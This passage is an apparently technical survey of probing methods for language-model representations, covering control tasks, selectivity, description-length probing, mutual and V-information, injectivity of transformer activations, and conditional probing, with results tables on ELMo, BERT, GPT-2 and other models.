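Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added a baseline, an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control scores.

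| Activations | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower because it does 6.0 points better on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because that layer is closer to the word vectors. A probe on the first layer can use a word's identity to predict its tag, so its slightly higher accuracy may come from this rather than from a better representation of grammar.

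The untrained network gives a stronger reason to look beyond accuracy. An MLP probe reached 97.1% accuracy on it and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so from accuracy alone, training seems to have added nothing to that layer. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 8.8 compared with 1.6 on the untrained network.

However, higher selectivity does not establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better, because a layer can become more selective just by losing information about which word is present, while its information about grammar stays the same. Hewitt and Liang also report that all probes were more selective on the second layer, but their bilinear probe for dependency edges had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

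### Measuring simplicity by description length

Selectivity judges a probe by how it does on a different task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that needs only the real one. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them have the same trained probe, she can use its predictions to compress the labels, at a cost of

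L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ)

Encoding a label takes one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.015 bits if the probe gave it 0.99. Without a probe, encoding one of 45 equally likely tags would take about 5.5 bits. The formula is the cross-entropy used in ordinary probe training, measured in bits.

But Bob does not have the trained probe, so Alice must send that too. A probe that has memorised thousands of words may predict the labels well but still take many bits to describe. Voita and Titov counted these bits in two ways.

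The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(zᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution that training produces. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β has moved from α. A weight that can vary a good deal without harming the predictions does not need a precise value, so it adds little to this term. The second term is the average code length of the labels. Voita and Titov chose an α that favours weights near zero, so training also removes neurons that the probe does not need.

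The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, and both she and Bob train the same probe on them from the same random starting point. She uses that probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with blocks that roughly double in size:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ p_θₛ(labels in block s + 1 | activations in block s + 1)

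K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, and θₛ is the probe trained on the first s blocks. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples gives a short code because it compresses nearly all the later blocks well.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the same ELMo tagging task and its control, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 consists of the word vectors before ELMo uses any context. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

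| Layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 64% more bits with the variational code and 75% more with the online code. Across ten probe settings at this layer, the control task had higher accuracy in eight and a shorter description length in none. The probes for random tags were also larger after pruning. At layer 1, the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260 neurons in its hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for real tags. Because the training procedure finds a suitably small probe, researchers don't have to search for one by hand.

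The two measures of simplicity disagree about ELMo's layers. Encoding the real part-of-speech tags takes fewer bits from layer 1 than from layer 2, so description length favors layer 1, as accuracy does, while selectivity favors layer 2. They disagree because description length is shorter whenever the tags are easier to predict, even if the probe predicts them from the word's identity, whereas selectivity subtracts what a probe could gain that way. The term "simple" is therefore too imprecise to settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

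Description length also depends on the form of the probe. In the number-agreement example, the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives every pair a probability of one half, so encoding 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits. A probe that multiplies the two features needs bits to describe one large weight, but almost none for the labels. A researcher comparing forms by description length would choose the second probe even if no component of the network multiplies those features.

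*Pareto Probing* (2020) plots a family of probes by accuracy and complexity instead of combining the two into one score for each probe. It keeps the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Researchers can then compare two layers along the whole curve these probes form, or by the area under it if complexity has an upper limit.

### The objection that memorising is not cheating

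In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. They point out that the best possible probe for a control task would be a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag a word had in training and the most common tag for any new word. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly. They see no reason to penalise memorising when learning a language involves so much of it.

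Hewitt and Liang built the control tasks so that only memorisation would work, so the lookup table's success on them is a weaker objection than it sounds. But it does expose a limit, because low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise without showing that it relied on memory in the real task.

The two groups also disagree about what probes' mistakes reveal. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co.", for plural ones. They suspected that the MLP had picked up the plural ending and the status as a name separately and combined them itself. The linear probe made this error less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so preferring the selective probe would lead to more misreadings. This disagreement matters little in practice for tagging, where the accuracies were 97.3%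 and 97.2%. It matters more for dependency edges, where the MLPs led by three to five points at default settings.

Pimentel and colleagues go further and reject the distinction between finding information and learning the task, because on their account a sentence's activations contain the same information as the sentence. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the distinction is valid in information theory too. They also compared control tasks with the alternative from Pimentel's group, which measures how much more a probe gains from the full activation than from the word alone. The errors of the two methods differ only in irrelevant terms, and in experiments both led to much the same choice of probes. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network might make information easier to extract without adding any. Hewitt and Liang's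 question can therefore be restated as whether the network has made the information easier to extract, and description length is one way to answer it.

### Properties that depend on the sentence

Memorising word types is a realistic shortcut for tagging, because a word's tag can often be predicted from the word alone. But it is a poor model of the shortcuts a probe might use for properties that depend on the whole sentence.

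Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Two of their tasks were to predict the distance from a word to its grammatical parent and the number of steps from the word to the root of the sentence. Selectivity was negative for both tasks at every point. But the probes improved on the real labels as training went on, and selectivity rose too, so the negative scores don't show that the models never represented sentence structure. Selectivity stayed below zero because the control task only requires the word's identity, which a linear probe can easily read from the residual stream.

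The same study also produced the opposite distortion. In some tasks, the probe had to predict statistics such as how often a pair or triple of tokens occurs. The researchers kept every pair or triple in the test data out of the training data, so the control probe had nothing useful to memorise and did worse than a constant guess. Subtracting its negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

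*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how language models count the characters in a word. It kept every word type in the test data out of the training data, so a probe that had memorised word types would do no better than chance. Because this split already blocks memorisation, the researcher does not need a control task to measure it.

Control tasks are also poorly suited to testing whether a network uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the directions that a probe relies on and checks whether the network gets worse at predicting words. Removing the directions that a control probe relies on erases the differences between words, which a language model needs for nearly everything it does. Researchers would learn little about the probe from the damage, so the study uses other controls.

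### A probe that two tests rank in opposite ways

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which selectivity contradicts another common test. They used GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, as its own probe. For tagging, they gave it a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and added a new output symbol for each tag. They put a trainable prefix equivalent to 200 tokens before the text and trained it to make GPT-2 predict the right symbol, without changing the model's own weights.

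They compared this prompting probe with an MLP and a linear probe, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights. A probe that succeeds on the random copy must be learning the task by itself, because the copy has learned nothing about language.

| Model | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
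| Trained | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random weights | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random weights | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random weights | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the trained model, the prompting probe has the highest control accuracy and the lowest selectivity of the three probes, so it is the worst by Hewitt and Liang's standard. But on the random copy, it scored 13.14% on real tags, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. By this test, it is the least able to learn the task on its own.

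Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that activations cannot help a probe predict random labels, so control accuracy is due entirely to the probe. If this were true, replacing the network with a random copy would not change control accuracy. But control accuracy fell for all three probes, including from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting and from 69.58% to 45.71% for the MLP. The trained activations cannot contain the random tags, but they can make words easier to tell apart, which makes any labels for those words easier to memorise.

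This undermines the claim that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers had already relied on control accuracy also depending on the activations, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task for one layer and 65.2% for the other. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, which makes it safer for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers or models.

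The random copy may not rank the probes correctly. The prompting probe works by steering GPT-2's own computations, and a network with random weights has little for it to steer. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation for the probe's failure on the random copy, and acknowledge that a trained prefix might still learn part of a task on its own. The failure could therefore reflect the probe's dependence on a working network rather than an inability to memorise.

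### A simple probe need not resemble the reader

Limiting a probe's capacity limits how much the probe can learn by itself, but does not determine which operation it performs. The MLP with two hidden units that solved the number-agreement example is far smaller than a bilinear probe with a million weights, but only the bilinear probe works the way an attention head does.

A strict limit can also make the probe weaker than the component it stands in for. Hewitt and Liang's favoured MLP for tagging had 10 hidden units. Each MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072, so it might read properties that a 10-unit probe misses.

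A defender of simple probes can answer that they are meant to measure how easily a property can be extracted, not to resemble the network's own way of reading it. Any modest probe can show whether training made parts of speech easier to extract, provided that researchers use the same one throughout. The two principles are also compatible. A researcher can build a probe in the form of an attention head, train a second copy on control labels, and check how much of the first probe's accuracy memorisation could explain. The control is still necessary because a probe that resembles an attention head may not be selective. Even if the control shows that the probe is selective, the network may not contain a head that reads the property.

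### Controls for shortcuts other than word identity

Control tasks are still a standard check, and Barez and colleagues devote a section of their survey to them. Several recent studies have changed what the control randomises, with very different results.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) draws a new random label for every token instead of one for every type. A probe then can't learn any rule that applies to held-out data, so control accuracy stays near chance whatever the probe's capacity. Subtracting control accuracy from the real probe's accuracy shows how far the real probe is above chance, but no longer tests for memorisation.

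*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a changing state through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. The labels keep their usual relation to position and to each other, but no longer match the sequence's content. On a task with nested brackets, the real probes scored 100% and the control probes scored about 24%, which a probe could reach using position alone.

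Position is also the main concern in Mehrafarin and Konstas's *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer 9,120 questions from 25 tasks by reasoning step by step. They then took the activation at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation alone, and tested it on questions it had not seen in training.

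Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by detecting only an activation's position in the reasoning, and nothing about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this.

- The origin control draws one random label for each position and gives it to every activation at that position. A probe can solve it only by recognising positions.
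- The within-position control takes the real labels at each position and shuffles them among the questions. If 30% of the activations at the tenth token recover the answer, 30% still do so after the shuffle, but which ones is random.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one. Chance is 0.5. The table gives averages over the 25 tasks.

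| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The origin control is closer to Hewitt and Liang's design, with positions in place of word types, and it has the same weakness. A score of 0.615 shows that the probe can recognise positions to some extent, but not how much this would help with the real labels. The within-position control measures this, because it preserves exactly the pattern that a probe could exploit. Position information raised LLaMA's score only from 0.5 to 0.552, so most of the 0.836 must come from something else in the activations. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 25 tasks in both models. It was lowest, at 0.042, for Qwen on causal judgement questions,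 where the probe itself was close to chance at 0.524.

The "something else" could be how easy the question is, rather than progress towards a solution. Activations at the same position come from different questions, and some questions are probably easier to recover than others. A probe that recognised easy questions would pass both controls. Ruling this out would require another control that keeps each question's success rate but shuffles the labels within its chain of reasoning.

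The within-position design also suggests a better control for word types. A researcher could shuffle the real tags among all the tokens of "love" instead of giving the word one random tag. The word would keep its usual mix of noun and verb, which answers the complaint about ambiguity, and the control score would measure how well a probe can do the real task from the word's identity alone. A probe that decides whether two tokens are grammatically related could rely on the distance between them, since a word's parent is often close by. None of Hewitt and Liang's three attachment rules tests for this shortcut, but shuffling the real labels among pairs at the same distance would.

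## The view that probes should extract all the information present

A researcher who only wants to know how much an activation reveals about a property has no reason to keep the probe simple. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues treat this as the question behind probing and conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. A probe's performance sets a lower bound on the information in the activations, so a weak probe underestimates it. The same theory implies that, under a mild assumption, the activations of every network hold exactly as much information as the text itself.

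### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a label Z is before anyone looks at the activation:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A tag that is equally likely to be noun or verb has an entropy of one bit. Suppose that the activation R takes only two values. When R is +1, the word is a noun 90% of the time, and when R is −1, it is a verb 90% of the time. The uncertainty that remains after seeing R is the conditional entropy H(Z | R), which here is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

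I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

In practice, the researcher does not know the true probabilities p, only the probabilities q that the probe assigns. The probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples is

H_q(Z | R) = H(Z | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so H(Z) − H_q(Z | R) can't exceed the true mutual information. The two are equal only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The table compares four probes on the noun–verb example.

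| Probability given to the likelier tag | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on the information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 |

The last three probes are equally accurate but give different bounds, so the best probe in this sense is the one with the lowest cross-entropy. The number-agreement example is an extreme case of a loose bound, because the best linear probe gives a bound of zero even though the two features together carry the full bit.

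### Estimates from the best available probes

Pimentel and colleagues applied the method to multilingual BERT, a 2018 transformer whose attention heads can use both earlier and later words in a sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes of various sizes and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. In English, part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

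They call the difference in information between BERT and fastText the gain from context. In theory it can't be negative, because BERT's vector for a word should also identify the word. But the estimate was negative in six of the eleven languages they tested, including −0.13 bits in Turkish, so even the best of 50 probes left errors large enough to reverse some comparisons. The estimate is a difference between two lower bounds, so it is not itself a bound. An imperfect probe on BERT lowers it, and one on fastText raises it.

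### Why raw information cannot rank layers or models

A network computes its activations from the sentence S, so R = f(S) for some function f. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that computing something from S cannot add information about Z:

I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; S)

If no two sentences share an activation, some function f⁻¹ recovers the sentence from R. Applying the inequality to that function gives

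I(Z; S) = I(Z; f⁻¹(R)) ≤ I(Z; R)

The two quantities must therefore be equal.

In the agreement example, the sentence is the pair (x, y). A network that computes 2x + y gets a different number for each of the four pairs, so it keeps the full bit of information about agreement. A network that keeps only x merges pairs that agree with pairs that don't, which leaves no information about agreement. A network that computes x + y merges only the two mismatched pairs, so it still keeps the full bit. Unique activations are therefore sufficient but not necessary for keeping all the information about agreement.

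Alain and Bengio had already used the fact that no layer can add information. The second step shows that no layer loses any either, so a perfect probe would do equally well on every layer of every such network, and on the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this makes the search for syntax in BERT "nonsensical" under their definition of probing. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, their later study of three models, uses a single estimate of the mutual information for all three, 31.2 bits per English sentence.

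The argument applies to untrained networks too, and real probes sometimes do better on them than on trained ones. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), probes on the first layer of two untrained recurrent networks tagged about 94% of words correctly. Networks trained to reproduce their input reached 91 to 92%, and networks trained to predict neighbouring sentences reached 89 to 91%. Only networks trained on translation or language modelling beat the untrained ones, scoring 94.5 to 96.1%. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) also reports strong results from an untrained sentence encoder, although that encoder took trained fastText vectors as input.

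*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained model with randomly reinitialised copies instead of with random guessing. One of its tests probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the locations of places. The trained model did only slightly better than the random copies, but by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

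### Whether every sentence has its own activation

Pimentel and colleagues assume that each sentence produces unique activations. They argue that two sentences are infinitesimally unlikely to produce the same vector, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Counting alone does not establish this, because a network that returned zero for every sentence would also map countably many sentences into an uncountable set of possible vectors.

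*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The proof concerns the last token's vector and has four steps.

1. If the network uses smooth activation functions, this vector is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.
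2. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is also real-analytic. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
3. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts. For example, an attention head can look at the first token where they differ and copy it. This rules out the first possibility.
4. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes cannot compress a region with positive volume into such a set, so training preserves the result.

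With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs, counting two vectors as identical only if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found no identical vectors in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

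However, Pimentel and colleagues assumed something stronger than this, that every token's vector is unique to its sentence. In a decoder-only model, the first word of "Love is blind" has the same vector as the first word of "Love your neighbour", because the model can't use later words to compute it. No probe on that vector can tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb, although the full sentence makes this clear. For a word in the middle of a sentence, the fair comparison is therefore with the text up to that word. This objection doesn't apply to BERT, which uses the words on both sides, but the theorem doesn't cover BERT.

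The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can take 2^65,536 values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 3,900-token prompts than that, so some must share a vector. This is a weak objection in practice because nearly all such prompts are meaningless strings.

Information can be lost much sooner when text is repetitive. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence of 1s with the same sequence with another 1 added. As the sequence grows, an extra identical token changes the attention average less and less. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the two final vectors was close to the limit of numerical precision at about 50 digits. Once rounding removes the difference, no probe on the final vector can recover the exact count. The vectors took longer to converge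 when the digits varied, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

Coarser rounding can also merge vectors. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no shared vectors in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding models' weights to 4 bits. These results are compatible because rounding activations merges nearby vectors directly, while rounding weights produces a slightly different network whose activations can remain precise.

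The assumption holds well for ordinary text at the last token. The more serious problem is that a probe may be unable to learn the function that recovers the information. Encrypting every sentence with the same key would preserve all the information about its grammar, since each sentence would have its own ciphertext, but no practical probe could tag the encrypted sentences. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the functions in their argument may be very hard to approximate and might require unreasonably large datasets. They recommend that future work define how easy information is to extract.

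### Limiting the number of labelled examples

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, keep powerful probes but limit their training data. They measure how much the activations lower cross-entropy when the probe is trained on N labelled examples. With unlimited data and a probe flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, this reduction becomes ordinary mutual information.

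They varied N from a single example to a language's whole annotated corpus. In English part-of-speech tagging, fixed random vectors for each word were much less informative than fastText when N was small, but slowly approached it as N grew. The theory predicts this, because both kinds of vector identify the word. When there were few examples for labelling grammatical relations, BERT and two related models gave negative information. Probes that used their activations overfitted the high-dimensional vectors and so predicted worse than probes that used only label frequencies.

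The result depends on a prior, a probability distribution over the probe's weights that the researcher sets before seeing any labels. Pimentel and Cotterell chose a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A narrower distribution would have constrained the probes more when data was scarce, which might have reduced the overfitting.

### Reporting the whole trade-off

*Pareto Probing* reports the whole frontier of best trade-offs between a probe's accuracy and complexity, because maximising accuracy alone leads back to the equal-information result and maximising simplicity alone favours representations that do little more than identify the word.

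For linear probes, the experiments' measures of complexity included the rank of the probe's matrix and its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For MLP probes, the researchers shuffled the labels among all the tokens and measured how well the probe could fit them on the training data. Unlike a control task, shuffling breaks the link between a word and its label, so this score measures pure memorisation.

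When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, fastText beat BERT at tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity, and so did "one-hot" vectors, which carry only a word's identity. This is partly because the task is easy, since a dictionary of each word's usual tag was 86% accurate in English. The measure may also have favoured the one-hot vectors. The probe learned these vectors during training, but the nuclear norm was calculated only from the probe's matrix, so it could have left out much of what the probe learned.

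The researchers responded by setting a harder task, recovering the full tree of grammatical relations in a sentence. They summarised each frontier by the area under it and measured complexity using shuffled labels.

| Representation | English | Turkish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fixed random vector per word | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
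| BERT | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

BERT has a clear lead in English and a small one in Turkish, but none in Marathi. These rankings depend on the researcher's choice of task, probe family and complexity measure. A frontier shows how a representation performs at each level of complexity, but if two frontiers cross, they don't show which representation is better overall.

### Judging the representation and the probe together

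Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, combine accuracy and complexity in a single number. They treat a representation and a type of probe as one model and calculate its Bayesian evidence, the probability it gave to the observed labels before any training:

p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

P specifies the probe's architecture and a prior over its weights θ. The integral averages over all possible weights instead of using only the best ones, so a flexible probe scores poorly if most of its possible weights predict something else.

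Suppose there are ten examples with yes-or-no labels. Probe A can produce only two patterns of labels and gives each a probability of 1/2. Probe B can produce all 1,024 patterns and gives each a probability of 1/1,024. If the real labels match one of A's patterns, A's evidence is 512 times as high as B's. If they match neither, A's evidence is zero and B's is higher. The −log₂ of the evidence is a code length, which in the first case is 1 bit for A and 10 bits for B. Immer and colleagues note that, for probabilistic probes, description length is equivalent to evidence.

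For each representation, they compared linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers, and chose the probe with the highest evidence. They tuned the prior's strength in the same way. The best probe varied across 28 tasks. For tasks about words and grammatical relations, it was usually an MLP, except on random vectors. For two of the four sentence tasks, it was linear for every representation, perhaps because the probes made little use of the activations and predicted the most common label. BERT was best at labelling grammatical relations in every language, while fastText was best at predicting tense and at all the word-level tasks in Turkish.

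Immer and colleagues report that random representations never beat trained ones, and see this as solving the problem of untrained networks, but they didn't test an untrained network. One of their random representations drew a new vector for every token and so contained no information, and the other gave each word a fixed vector. An untrained network preserves both the words and their context, which is why probes trained on its representations can do well even on held-out sentences. It remains open whether such a network would have lower model evidence than a trained one.

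They also criticise *Pareto Probing* for depending on a measure of complexity, but their own prior plays much the same role, since it determines which functions count as simple. *Pareto Probing* had already warned that researchers can "hack" a prior to favour the probes they prefer. Choosing the prior's strength by evidence removes one decision, but researchers still have to choose the architectures and the form of the prior.

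### Choosing a restriction to fit the question

The equal-information argument established that when activations identify their text, differences between probing results come from limits on the probe or its training. Researchers therefore have to justify those limits by the question they are studying.

For some questions, the probe should not be limited. If a company wants to know whether stored activations expose its users' messages, it needs to know the most that anyone could extract. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the model reproduces the stored activation. The algorithm recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. The equal-information result is the useful answer here because it implies that storing the activations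 amounts to storing the text.

Limiting the number of examples makes sense if the aim is to save on labelling, but studying how a network arranges a property requires a different restriction. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) investigates whether properties are concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. It selects probes by their estimate of mutual information, but acknowledges that this score does not match the study's goal of finding where the information lies.

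When the question is what a particular attention head could read, the head's own architecture sets the probe's limits, and none of these restrictions fits. The head does not learn from a few thousand labelled examples, and a simplicity prior does not limit a probe to comparing tokens by a query-key product, as the head does.

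## The view that a probe should copy the component that reads the activations

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe meant to estimate how much information a component could use should have the same architecture as that component. They call this the architectural bottleneck principle. To estimate what an attention head could read, for example, a researcher would train a probe with the head's architecture, starting from random weights. If even the best weights fail to extract a property, no training could have enabled the component to extract it.

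They compare the method to an ablation in reverse. In an ablation, a researcher removes a component and measures how much worse the network performs, which shows that the component matters but not what it contributes. In their method, the researcher freezes the network up to the component, trains a fresh copy of the component on one task, and measures how well the copy performs.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that the principle connects the three earlier views. A linear probe is the right choice for the last layer of a network that ends in an unembedding, because it has the same form as the unembedding. Copying a component that can compute almost anything amounts to looking for all the information present. Copying a component also limits the probe's capacity without a separate rule about simplicity, since the component has a fixed size. This last connection is the weakest, because some components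 are large enough to memorise a great deal.

### Information for a limited reader

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is why it can't tell one layer from another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this reader with one that can use only the functions in a chosen set V. Each function f takes an activation r and returns a probability for every label z. The uncertainty that remains for such a reader is the V-entropy:

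H_V(Z | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](z)]

This is the expected cross-entropy of the best function in V. (Strictly, it is an infimum, since the best value may only be approached.) H_V(Z) is the same quantity when the functions receive no activation. V-information is the difference:

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

Xu and colleagues add one condition on V. If a function in V can output some set of probabilities, V must also contain a function that outputs those probabilities for every activation. The reader can then always ignore the activation, so V-information is never negative. Most probes meet the condition because setting some of their weights to zero makes them ignore their input.

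When V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. For smaller sets the two can differ, as in the number-agreement example with all four combinations of x and y equally common. Values are in bits.

| The activation holds | Mutual information | V = linear probes | V = probes that can multiply x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x and y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x, y and xy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

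A layer that computes xy adds nothing to the mutual information, but it raises the V-information for linear probes from zero to one bit. The data-processing inequality therefore does not hold for V-information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message also increases V-information. It can therefore differ between layers, and between trained and untrained networks.

Pimentel and colleagues divide V-information by mutual information to get the share that the reader can extract, which they call the V-coefficient:

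C_V = I_V(R → Z) / I(R; Z)

They state that V-information can't exceed 100% of the mutual information, but this requires V to include a predictor that gives the labels' true overall frequencies. Suppose that 90% of labels are "yes" and the activation reveals each label, so the mutual information equals the labels' entropy, 0.47 bits. Suppose also that the reader can only give "yes" a probability of 0.99, 0.5 or 0.01. Its best cross-entropy is 0.68 bits without the activation and 0.01 bits with it, so the V-information is 0.66 bits, more than the mutual information. The condition is easy to meet for part-of-speech tags but may not be for whole sentence trees.

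### Conditional probing

Researchers often want to know what information an activation adds to a simpler baseline, such as the word's identity. They usually train one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, then subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this method fails when the activation and the baseline hold different parts of the answer.

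Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common and that 90% of words always take the same tag. The other 10% are words like "love", which are nouns half the time. The word's identity gives 0.9 bits about the tag, and an activation that records the tag only for ambiguous words gives 0.1 bits. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.8 bits, as if the activation were worse than useless, although it holds exactly the information that the word's identity lacks.

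Conditional probing gives the first probe both vectors side by side. The second probe receives the baseline with zeros in place of the activation. In the example, the first probe has no uncertainty left and the second has 0.1 bits, so the difference is 0.1 bits. With cross-entropy as the score, this difference estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

Hewitt and colleagues applied this to the disputed ranking of ELMo's two layers. They used linear probes, with ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline. The table gives the results in bits.

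| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Type of grammatical relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

The first layer stays ahead, but its lead on parts of speech halves. So Hewitt and Liang were partly right to suspect that the first layer benefits from making words easy to identify. In RoBERTa, a transformer, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers, but conditional probing showed that most of the information that fades is already available from the word vector.

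Conditional probing works with any type of probe, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of probe family, V, open. They describe this choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property and say that the reasons for it should come from outside the measurement. Copying the component that reads the activations provides such a reason.

### Building the attentional probe

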